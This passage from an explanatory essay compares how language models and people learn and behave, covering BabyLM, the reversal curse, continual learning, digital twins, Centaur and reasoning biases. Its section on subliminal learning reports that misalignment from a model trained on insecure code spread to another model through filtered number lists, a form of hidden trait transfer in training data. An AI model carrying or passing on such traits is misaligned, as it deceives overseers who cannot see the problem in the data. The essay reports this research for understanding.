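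The agent also had a table of how similar the actions were, which let it apply what it learned about one action to others. The similarity between two actions was 6 minus the difference in their moral scores, so saving a life was more like walking the dog (4) than like stealing a wallet (1). The researchers then made the table less accurate by replacing the scores of up to 80 actions with random ones before calculating the similarities. They ran 4,500 simulations for each of two kinds of agent.

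Agents with less accurate tables earned less, took more immoral actions and needed longer to learn. Even agents whose table had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the true one did better than a standard method with no table. This matters for safety because an agent that learns in the real world can do harm while it is still learning.

But the researchers calculated the accurate table from the same scores that the agent had to learn. The experiment therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that an agent learns which actions are wrong more easily if it already knows which ones are morally alike. Human representations contain much besides morality. For example, stealing a wallet and returning one are similar in many ways, and an agent that relied on those similarities would wrongly judge them morally alike. The agents with less accurate tables also still learned, though more slowly, so the result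 supports the view that human-like representations are useful, but not that they are necessary.

A later version of the study addresses part of this criticism. People judged written descriptions of actions on ten values, including honesty and fairness, and the researchers collected similarity judgements from both people and language models. Agents again learned faster and more safely when their similarity judgements were closer to people's. These agents were still simple programs that received a reward for every choice, whereas an AI adviser may never find out that its advice was unfair.

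Moral judgements often depend on fine distinctions, such as the one between persuasion and manipulation. For objects, models and people agree least on distinctions within a category, but nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of moral concepts. If it is, an AI could learn from human examples to recognise obvious manipulation and still disagree with people about borderline cases.

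## Do AI systems learn the way people do, and will future ones?

A model can share a concept such as "bird" with people even if it learned the concept differently. The difference matters for prediction because how a system learns affects what it will learn next and how it will change with experience.

### How much language it takes

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That adds up to 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need roughly 200,000 years to hear that much.

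BabyLM is a yearly contest to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. In the main track of the first contest in 2023, entrants could use 100 million words. The winner, ELC-BERT, scored 0.74 overall, against 0.71 for Llama 2. The best entry scored only about 3% below people on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

So text with about as many words as a child encounters seems to contain enough information to learn most English grammar. But ELC-BERT learned less efficiently than a child. It went through its text more than 450 times, or about 45 billion words in total. Its lead over Llama 2 also came mostly from a test of whether models generalise by grammar or by superficial cues. Llama 2 scored higher on language understanding, by 0.84 to 0.78.

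The organisers have since limited entrants to about ten passes through the training data, because a child is unlikely to hear the same material hundreds of times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, add that models trained on so little data can't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Large models can do this, and so can a child who learns a card game by watching a few rounds.

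*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word track in September 2026. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine designed the model and ran the experiments. The model averaged 53.15 on seven language tests. On the one covering everyday physical knowledge, the leading entries scored between 36 and 41, and guessing would give 37.5.

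The contest now also scores human-likeness by checking whether a model's predictions help explain people's reading times and whether it learns words in the same order as children. Qiushi Engine's model scored 4.10. Of the ten entries that Yang and colleagues compare, the one with the best language score, 53.59, had a human-likeness score of −3.72. It must have tended to learn words early when children learn them late. Limiting a model to the number of words a child encounters evidently doesn't make it learn like a child.

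Children also see and touch things and talk with people, which might explain why they learn so efficiently. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no contest entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' own models, and that no entry that learned by interacting with a teacher model beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence about children, because few teams entered and current designs may be bad at using images.

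### Facts that work in only one direction

People and AI systems also differ in some of what they can do with a fact they have learned. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues invented facts about fictional people, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*, and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the text put the name first, the model never gave the right name from the description, and it assigned that name no higher a probability than a random name. The researchers called this failure the reversal curse.

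GPT-4 also had trouble reversing real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

The likely cause is that a sentence with the name first trains the model to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description. Human memory also depends on order, which is why the alphabet is hard to recite backwards. But a person who had learned that Barrington directed the film could normally say who directed it.

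Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what training stores. Developers can reduce it by adding training text that states facts in both orders. They can also use a different kind of model, such as LLaDA (2025), which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. When researchers gave LLaDA a line of a Chinese poem, it was almost as good at recalling the previous line as the next one, while GPT-4o was much worse at recalling the previous line than the next. An agent that can search, or list candidates and check them, can often avoid the problem. Since the curse depends on how a model is trained, it would be a mistake to predict it for AI in general.

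### A love of owls, learned from numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

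Worse traits spread in the same way. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write numbers. They removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on other numbers.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the numbers probably don't contain information about owls that any reader could learn. A toy example shows what may happen instead. Suppose a model has two adjustable settings, a and b, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is a + b, and some property of the numbers it writes is 2a + b. Training it to like owls moves both settings equally, say to 1. Its liking for owls rises to 2 and, as a side effect, the property of its numbers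 rises to 3.

A second copy, with both settings still at 0, then trains to write numbers with the value 3. Standard training moves a twice as far as b, because a has twice the effect, and ends at a = 1.2 and b = 0.6. The copy's liking for owls is now 1.8, although its training data included nothing about owls. In a different model, whose liking for owls was a − 2b, the same change would leave that liking at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if two models share a starting point, a small enough step towards imitating one model's outputs never moves the other model away from the first, whatever the outputs are about.

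A person wouldn't come to love owls by copying out a friend's random numbers, but a language model might pick up a preference from numbers that another model generated. Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a trait could spread between them through data that looks harmless. Developers who relied on research about how attitudes spread among people would not anticipate this.

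### Using what was learned somewhere new

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews comparisons between models and people and concludes that models are mostly less efficient at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. In one study, people and models judged how pairs of sentences from computer science papers were logically related. Experts scored 89 out of 100 on a standard measure, non-experts 80 and the best model 77. In another study, researchers reworded textbook planning problems, such as choosing what to pack in a knapsack. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell quickly as the number of items grew, and a simple rule of always taking the best-looking next step often did as well as the models or better.

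Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The best model in the study of scientific sentences lost only about 2 points when it was moved to an unfamiliar subfield. The planning study didn't test people. Lappin also describes a grammar test in which models did worse than chance on long nested sentences. Another researcher pointed out that people in such experiments get instructions, but the models had been given none. With two examples in the prompt, a small model did at least as well as people, and a larger one beat them on almost every structure.

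The reasoning tests also mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, well before the mathematical results of 2026. Lappin's review is therefore stronger evidence that models need more examples than people do, and weaker evidence that they can't reason in unfamiliar areas.

### Learning on the job

People keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing". To update a model, engineers have to gather new data and train it again. A model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but it starts the next conversation without that information unless it has saved notes.

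For decades, the main obstacle to continual learning seemed to be that neural networks tended to forget old skills. The blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size has made this much less serious, since large models keep most of what they learn as they go through several very different stages of training. The bigger gap between models and people is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better for it. Models have trained on a huge number of tasks but still don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

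Dupoux and colleagues also distinguish learning by observing from learning by acting. Babies learn a lot by observing, and in this they resemble AI. At six months they can tell monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, but by nine months, after seeing mostly people, they can no longer do it with monkeys. A network that learns to predict its data also adapts to whatever is common in it. But babies learn to walk by trying, and they roll and crawl first, which they don't copy from adults. A toddler with a new toy can switch between trying things, watching a friend and asking for help. An AI system learns from examples and from its own attempts in separate stages, and engineers decide when each stage starts and what the system practises.

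Even imitation works differently in people. A language model can output the word it predicts, but a child who predicts what her mother will say must still discover which movements of the tongue and lips produce that sound. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes concludes that people don't learn by imitation in the sense that models do, but copy others because they want to, often out of admiration. He told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that wishes such as being nice to friends or impressing people ultimately come from the brain's innate reward system. A language model can learn friendly behaviour from text without any such innate drive.

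### Sealed in a box

Byrnes thinks language models copy what people know but not how they learn it. In the discussion of his February 2026 essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines training a model on the diaries of 1,000 people who spend a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He expects the model to learn category theory and all the usual beginners' misunderstandings. It could imitate "Joe today" and Joe a month later, but he doesn't expect it to learn how Joe got from one to the other well enough to invent a field that nobody had written about.

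Byrnes then imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Between 30,000 BC and today, humanity invented writing, science and industry with no outside teacher, but Byrnes believes that someone who opened the box would find nothing comparable. If the models kept their discoveries as notes, the notes would have to grow into whole sciences unlike anything in their training. If they trained on their own ideas, something would have to select the good ones, or errors would pile up. He argues that this selection would have to depend on what works, and that over the centuries its influence on the models would replace that of human text. He also expects it to make their motives ruthless, which a later section discusses.

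One commenter replied that people did invent writing, so a perfect imitator of people would too, and models that failed in the box would just be poor imitators. This is logically correct but leaves open whether any practical system could imitate people that well. In the discussion of a related post, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes points out that a learner changes its long-term settings over millions of steps, while a model with fixed settings would have to reproduce the result using only its temporary activity.

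Byrnes gives the example of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Suppose a developer removed all of it from the training text and then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on them. Each sentence explains one unfamiliar concept using others, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before it writes its next token. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so after a few weeks she can understand a page that meant nothing to her at first.

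Another commenter answered that a model can write explanations for itself. The model can turn a conclusion from its last layer into text, which its first layer can use at the next step, and reinforcement learning could reward useful notes. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that more text would meet the same difficulty. Neither could settle the matter, because nobody had run the experiment. A third participant thought the limit came from the design of today's networks, and that a network with a lasting internal memory might learn how to learn by imitation.

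A smaller experiment could test the claim directly. Researchers could record a program as it gradually learns a game, train an imitator on the first half of the record, and see whether the imitator keeps improving beyond the point where the record stops. A commenter thought an existing study had shown this, but retracted the comment after Byrnes questioned how to read one of the study's graphs. Byrnes compared the study's imitator to someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat the boss in a video game and then beats it in five minutes, having learned the friend's trick without learning how to discover new ones.

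### How far recent work answers Byrnes

Several methods now let a system keep what it learns. Most chat services save notes about their users. Developers can also move a document's content into a model's settings by training the model to answer without the document as it would with it. In February 2026 the company Sakana released Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the model, without the usual training. Notes work quickly, but they take up room in the prompt and can mislead the model on later tasks. Knowledge trained into the settings lasts better but is harder to correct when it goes out of date.

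One commenter suggested treating a series of models as a single learner. In this sense, ChatGPT has learned from its mistakes. Users complained about invented legal citations, developers changed the training, and later versions did better. But in this case the developers did much of the learning.

These methods undermine the idea that language models can't learn after training. They don't refute Byrnes's narrower claim, because most of them rely on a learning procedure that engineers wrote, rather than one the model picked up by imitating people. He would be wrong in a more important way if such additions were enough for the box. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that notes, retrieval and retraining together might be enough.

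AI models' mathematical results in 2026 also weaken his case. Part of his evidence was that models fall back on familiar concepts when the work becomes truly new, but they have since solved problems that had defeated specialists for decades. He admitted to Shapira that he would probably not have predicted how much language models could do by early 2026. However, the models mostly worked in short, separate runs. Their success shows that a discovery doesn't require continual learning, but it doesn't show whether discoveries would build on one another for centuries without it.

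### Four directions for future systems

The leading developers are mainly adding more reinforcement learning to language models, and this is making the models more capable. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These systems learn very differently from a child, but they first learn from an enormous amount of human behaviour. If developers continue this way, future AI will probably keep a good deal of human knowledge and manner, though less where training rewards something else.

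In 2025 David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Such an agent would act over months or years, and its rewards would come from the world instead of from people's opinions of its answers. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Such an agent would learn more like an animal does, continually and from the consequences of its actions. But Silver and Sutton expect it to find non-human ways of reasoning, as AlphaZero found unfamiliar plans in chess.

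Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants AI to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the AI's own actions would change. V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting missing parts in an abstract form, without reproducing every pixel. After training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were new to it. LeCun has since left Meta to build such systems at a new company, AMI Labs.

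Dupoux and colleagues propose a design that goes further, combining learning by observation with learning by action and adding a controller that decides when to use each. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would adjust the controller and the system's starting state over many simulated lifetimes. They present this as a roadmap, so nobody yet knows how well it would work. The design is based on how children learn, but a robot that learned this way in a warehouse might understand falling boxes as we do without knowing what an apology is.

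Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to work even more like the brain, which combines reinforcement learning, planning and a learned model of the world. He thinks someone will eventually reverse-engineer or reinvent the brain's method, but no such system existed in 2026, and some of his critics doubt that the brain has a simple method to find. Even if he is right, such an AI would not automatically behave like a person, because people's social drives come from a particular reward system and developers would have to build in an equivalent.

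The term "brain-like" can therefore mislead. A system may learn as people do and still behave less like them than a chatbot does, because it has copied less from them. People remember more when they spread their practice over several days, and that finding might well apply to a machine that learns the way the brain does. Whether that machine would return a favour is a separate question, and it may be easier to predict whether a language model would, because the model was trained on many stories about favours.

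## How well do findings about people predict what models do?

The most direct way to find out whether results from psychology and economics experiments on people apply to language models is to run the same experiments on models. Some researchers have the model answer as itself. Others tell it to answer as a particular person, such as a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio. The second method tests whether a model can predict how people behave, but a model that can do this may not behave that way itself.

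### Predicting average effects

In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues released a large test of the second kind, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message, others read a different one or none, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same material along with an invented participant's age, education, ethnicity and politics, and asked it to estimate that person's answers. They took the difference between its average answers for two groups as its prediction of the message's effect.

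In the 2024 version, the predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85. The figure was 0.90 for experiments still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered their results.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real effects. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz. Perhaps GPT-4 learned what people believe about human behaviour, including their exaggerated idea of how easily a message changes minds. Its predictions were also less accurate for a separate set of 15 very large studies, but still about as accurate as those of groups of experts.

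TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes similar results from other work on averages. GPT-4 wrote personality questions based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook, then predicted the average answer to each. Its predictions correlated with the average answers of 600 people at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. The questions were new, so again the model must have used general knowledge of how people describe themselves.

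Models match human results less reliably when an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participant. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect might be that praise makes people work harder, and an interaction might be that it does so only for beginners. GPT-4 also often showed an effect where the human experiment had found none. Someone who relied on such results to predict human behaviour would expect too many effects and would often be wrong about when they occur.

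### Why good averages can hide bad predictions of individuals

A model can predict every group average well and still be unable to predict how one person differs from another. Suppose four people rate three messages from 0 to 10, and a model predicts each rating.

| | Ann | Ben | Cai | Dee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A, real rating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Message A, prediction | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
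| Message B, real rating | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Message B, prediction | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Message C, real rating | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Message C, prediction | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The real averages are 4, 5 and 7, and the predicted ones are 3, 5 and 9. Their correlation is 1 because the model puts the messages in the right order with the right relative gaps. The model also doubles every difference between messages, but that doesn't affect the correlation. Within each message, however, the correlation between the predictions and the four people's ratings is 0, because the predictions don't capture that Dee is more enthusiastic than Ann.

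The correlation for individuals also depends on how researchers calculate it. Ann rated the messages 1, 2 and 4, and the model predicted 4, 6 and 10 for her, which again gives a correlation of 1. So the model's predictions look perfect when researchers compare across messages for one person, even though the same predictions look worthless across people for one message.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model that answers on behalf of one real person, using a lot of information about them. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that twins based on interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers to a long-running national survey 86% as consistently as the people did when they retook it. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example,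 the twins get about 69% right.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well GPT-4.1 could simulate specific people. They gave it each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The people and their simulated "digital twins" then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was 0.20, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

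One reason for the gap is that Peng and colleagues compared people with each other on each question, whereas Park's team calculated correlations across questions for each person. As with Ann's ratings, the second method can give a high figure even if the twins' answers don't reflect how people differ. Peng and colleagues' method is usually more useful, because a researcher is more likely to ask who will buy a product than which questions a given person will answer with a higher number.

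The twins looked better on a measure of how close their answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. But random answers scored 0.629, and the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age and party. The hundreds of other answers helped the twins rank people, but hardly brought the twins' answers closer to what each person said.

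Even the twins' averages were not very accurate, differing from the people's by about a third of a standard deviation on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that a researcher would get roughly the same accuracy by asking ten people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

### What AI respondents get wrong in polls

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tried the same approach with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It made a twin for each of several thousand people on its survey panel and asked the twins the questions those people had answered. The results for nearly 300 questions were off by an average of 12 percentage points (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

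The twins agreed with each other far more than people do. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), every twin thought China had been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 62% of people. Similarly, 98% of twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42% of people.

Low temperatures have a similar effect. If a model estimates that each of 100 people has a 62% chance of saying yes and then gives the likelier answer for each, it will answer yes for all 100. Pew's twins may not have worked exactly like this, but a model that always gives its most probable answer will leave out minority answers. Removing variation helped the chess models in *Transcendence* beat the players they had learned from, but it makes a model worse at portraying people who disagree.

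The twins' opinions were also out of date. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) compares their approval of President Trump with the public's. The public's approval was 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, but the twins' was 46% both times, close to the public's level a year earlier. The twins of Democrats were nearly right, and most of the error came from Republicans, whose approval had fallen to 69% by April while their twins' stayed at 88%.

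Models did much better in Hewitt and Ashokkumar's study partly because an experiment measures a difference between groups. If a model overestimates support for a policy by ten points whichever message people read, the error disappears when the researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. In a poll, the whole error remains. Evidence that a model responds to a change as people do is therefore weak evidence that its baseline answers match theirs.

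### Centaur

If general-purpose models are poor stand-ins for people, training them on people's behaviour might help. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a model meant to predict what people will do in any psychology experiment that can be put into words. The training data covered 160 experiments, more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices, according to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), the version published in *Nature*.

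The researchers rewrote each participant's session as text describing the task, then each choice the person made and any feedback they got. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama to predict the choices, keeping its original parameters fixed and training a small set of new ones, about 0.15% of the total. Training scored only the model's predictions of the choices, not of the instructions.

For participants it hadn't trained on, Centaur typically gave the option the person chose a probability of about 64%, compared with about 56% for ordinary Llama and 57% for the theories psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur also predicted people's choices when researchers changed a task about choosing spaceships to find treasure on alien planets, replacing the spaceships with magic carpets. It did so too in a task with three options where the training version had two, and in logical reasoning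 tasks, which weren't in the training data.

Centaur's predictions are impressive, but critics deny that they make it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would probably do just as well on any data with statistical patterns, whether or not the data came from people. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues showed that it lacks some basic human limits. In a memory test where people can usually repeat about seven digits, Centaur could repeat as many as 256.

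Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was using the instructions. They replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always pick the same option. Any cooperative participant would have followed it, but Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. It was probably relying on patterns that appear in people's sequences of choices whatever the task, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice.

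A model can still help explain people's behaviour even if it produces that behaviour in a different way. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had recommended each. Binz and colleagues had another AI model suggest a strategy, which was to count the recommendations and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Centaur predicted people's choices much better than this strategy, so the researchers looked at where the two disagreed. They found that people sometimes chose a product with fewer recommendations if a more reliable expert had recommended it. A simple rule that weighed both the number of recommendations and the experts' reliability then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, with the advantage that people can read it.

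In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual answers from 210 past experiments. In new studies, their best model matched the spread of people's answers 26% more closely than the model they started from did. However, Peng and colleagues found that Centaur made worse digital twins than GPT-4.1 did. Together, these results suggest that training can make a model behave more like people, but that this carries over only partly beyond the training data.

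### Can a model think like a particular scholar?

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to distinguish copying what someone does from copying how they think. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and sorted each person's papers by topic. They then gave a model a researcher's earlier work and tested whether it could approach the newest topic as that researcher would, from setting out the problem to proposing a solution. Because the topic had changed, the model had to pick up something more general than the researcher's methods, such as a habit of looking for flaws in the data first.

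Three senior PhD students judged about 400 of these attempts by GPT-5.1 and a large Qwen model. In roughly half, they thought the model had at least tried to apply the researcher's way of thinking, but in more than 95% of that half it ended up imitating behaviour instead. They counted only seven attempts as successes, although some of the models had been given papers on the new topic. Training smaller models on the researchers' papers brought their wording closer to the originals but didn't reliably bring their way of thinking closer, and a single model trained on all the researchers' papers got worse at matching how they think.

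The result is suggestive but not conclusive. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, and a paper's introduction is a tidy account written after the work was done. The study also had no human comparison, so a colleague who had read the same papers might have failed just as often.

### Famous tests and altered versions

A model may behave like a participant in a famous experiment because its training data included descriptions of the experiment. Peng and colleagues saw this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version.

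Something similar happened with tests of whether a child understands that other people can have false beliefs. In one, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe a version by Tomer Ullman in which the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed this easier one, still answering that the person expected chocolate. Later work traced many such errors to models failing to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. When researchers stated this explicitly, models often answered correctly.

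GPT-3.5 is an old model, and GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on 40 false-belief tasks written from scratch for another study. The more lasting problem is that a pass is weaker evidence of a wider ability in a model than in a child. A child who passes the popcorn test can almost certainly handle a transparent bag, so psychologists can infer a much wider ability from one short test. That inference rests on what they know about children, so a researcher testing a model has to check the altered versions too.

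### Biases in reasoning

Like people, models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All roses need water, and all tulips need water, so no roses are tulips". Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported this bias in several models in 2024. They also found that the models, again like people, were better at checking whether someone had broken a rule when the rule was realistic, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it was about arbitrary letters and numbers.

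The models may have copied this bias, but it can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arguments a person meets are valid 80% of the time when the conclusion is believable and 20% of the time when it isn't, and that the person judges the logic correctly 80% of the time. An argument that seems invalid to them still has a 50% chance of being valid if its conclusion is believable, but only about a 6% chance if it isn't. If they judged the logic correctly 99% of the time, the 50% chance would fall to about 4%. So if models have this bias for the same reason, it should fade as they get better at logic.

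Newer models already make fewer of the intuitive errors that people make. Suppose a coat and a scarf cost £130 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Many people answer that the scarf costs £30, but it costs £15. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues gave models and people new puzzles of this type. The smallest models mostly gave confused answers. Larger versions of GPT-3 increasingly gave the tempting wrong answer, as people do. GPT-4 solved 96% of the puzzles, compared with 38% for people. The better models did well even when the researchers stopped them from writing out their working.

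As language models improved, their answers to such puzzles went from nonsense to human-like mistakes to correct answers. Someone who had tested only the GPT-3 models could have concluded that models were becoming more human as they grew. Human error rates on these puzzles are now almost useless for predicting what a strong model will do.

Models can also overestimate people's rationality. In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues asked several models to predict how people choose between gambles. Many people would take a certain £45 over a 50% chance of £100, although the gamble is worth £50 on average. The models' predictions were closer to the choices that maximise average winnings than to the choices people actually made, particularly when the models reasoned step by step.

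Yet when Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone wanted from their choices, the models' answers closely matched people's. People, like the models, tend to assume that others choose rationally. The models seem to have learned how people explain each other's behaviour better than how people behave. A great deal of writing contains such explanations.

Peng and colleagues' twins had the same fault. They answered questions with right answers perfectly, even when the people they represented did not. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose a product when a clearly inferior version of it is also on offer. But researchers have found that social persuasion techniques that work on people, such as appeals to authority, can also influence models.

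### What reasoning does to likeness

If models become less like people when they reason step by step, models trained to reason should play economic games less like people do. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested this with a game in which each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a shared pot. The pot is doubled and divided equally. With four players, someone who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so each player does better by keeping the points. But if they all contribute, each ends up with 200.

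GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason, contributed only 20% of the time. GPT-4o also became much less cooperative when the researchers prompted it to think in several steps first. People in games like this typically start by contributing around half of their points. GPT-4o was therefore much more generous than people and o1 much more selfish, so a finding about people would not have predicted how either model behaved.

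When 21 laboratories repeated an experiment from a well-known 2012 study, they found that taking time to think had little or no effect on how selfish people were. The original study had suggested that it makes people more selfish, which would make o1 seem like an extreme version of a calculating person. o1 may just have worked out that it would end up with more points by keeping them, which is the answer economics textbooks give.

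The evidence is less clear for surveys. In 2025 Tiancheng Hu and colleagues introduced SimBench, which tests how well models predict the spread of people's answers in 20 datasets. Larger models did better, but letting them reason for longer didn't help. Post-training improved predictions where most people agree and made them worse where people are divided. In the Pew results, Claude Opus 4.6 also gave a badly distorted picture of public opinion, even though it is a far stronger model than GPT-4.

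These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because newer models also differ in their data, size and personality. Still, there is fairly strong evidence that reasoning training makes models less like human participants on questions with a right or most profitable answer. On other questions, models already differed from people, and more reasoning does not seem to reduce the difference.

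### Errors that come from predicting text

Some of the best predictions about models come from thinking about their training rather than about people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues (2024) argued that a system trained to predict text should do worse on a task when the right answer is unlikely text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

They tested this with a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 decoded the hidden message correctly 51% of the time when it was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. GPT-4 was also much worse at codes that move letters by a different number of places, which are no harder in principle but are less common on the internet. The same research found the GPT-4 letter-counting errors described earlier.

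People make mistakes related to GPT-4's. A proofreader can miss a wrong word because they expected the right one. But someone who decodes a message letter by letter with a table should do about as well with a strange sentence as with an ordinary one. Studies of human code-breaking wouldn't have led anyone to expect GPT-4's errors, while McCoy and colleagues predicted them from how it was trained.

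Reasoning reduces these errors but has not always removed them. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1 later in 2024, it was much better at the codes, but its accuracy still ranged from about 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. An agent that can run programs can now avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code to decode the message. It is less clear whether the strongest models of 2026 still make such errors when no such tool applies, such as when they have to notice that one clause of a contract differs slightly from the standard wording.

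### When findings about people carry over

Most of the successful predictions in these studies fit the copying route. GPT-4 was good at predicting how messages affect Americans, which people have written a great deal about, and the twins showed a default effect only in the version of the experiment that could have been described in their training data. If copying is the cause, a finding should carry over best when people often write about the behaviour and the situation resembles the ones they describe. Pew's twins failed where opinion had recently changed, and Peng and colleagues' twins failed to predict what sets one person apart from others.

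Few of the results clearly depend on a shared task. The influence of believable conclusions on logical reasoning is the best candidate, and the calculation above suggests that even this will shrink as models improve. A shared task can also lead a model to behave differently from most people. A perfect player of the shared-pot game would keep the points, and o1 came closer to that than people do.

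None of the results requires people and models to share a mechanism, and several are evidence against it. Centaur doesn't have the seven-digit memory limit that people have, and GPT-4 no longer makes intuitive errors that people have kept making through decades of testing. Findings that depend on a limit of the human brain therefore seem the least likely to apply to a model, unless it is imitating someone with that limit.

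Averages need particular care, because a finding about people usually describes a group whose members vary, while copies of one model may all behave alike. If 80% of employees would report a fraud they discovered, and ten employees discover one and decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about one in ten million. Suppose the ten are instead copies of one model, and there is an 80% chance that the model is the kind that reports fraud. If the copies always make the same decision, the chance that none of them reports it is one in five.

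## Would a powerful AI share human motives?

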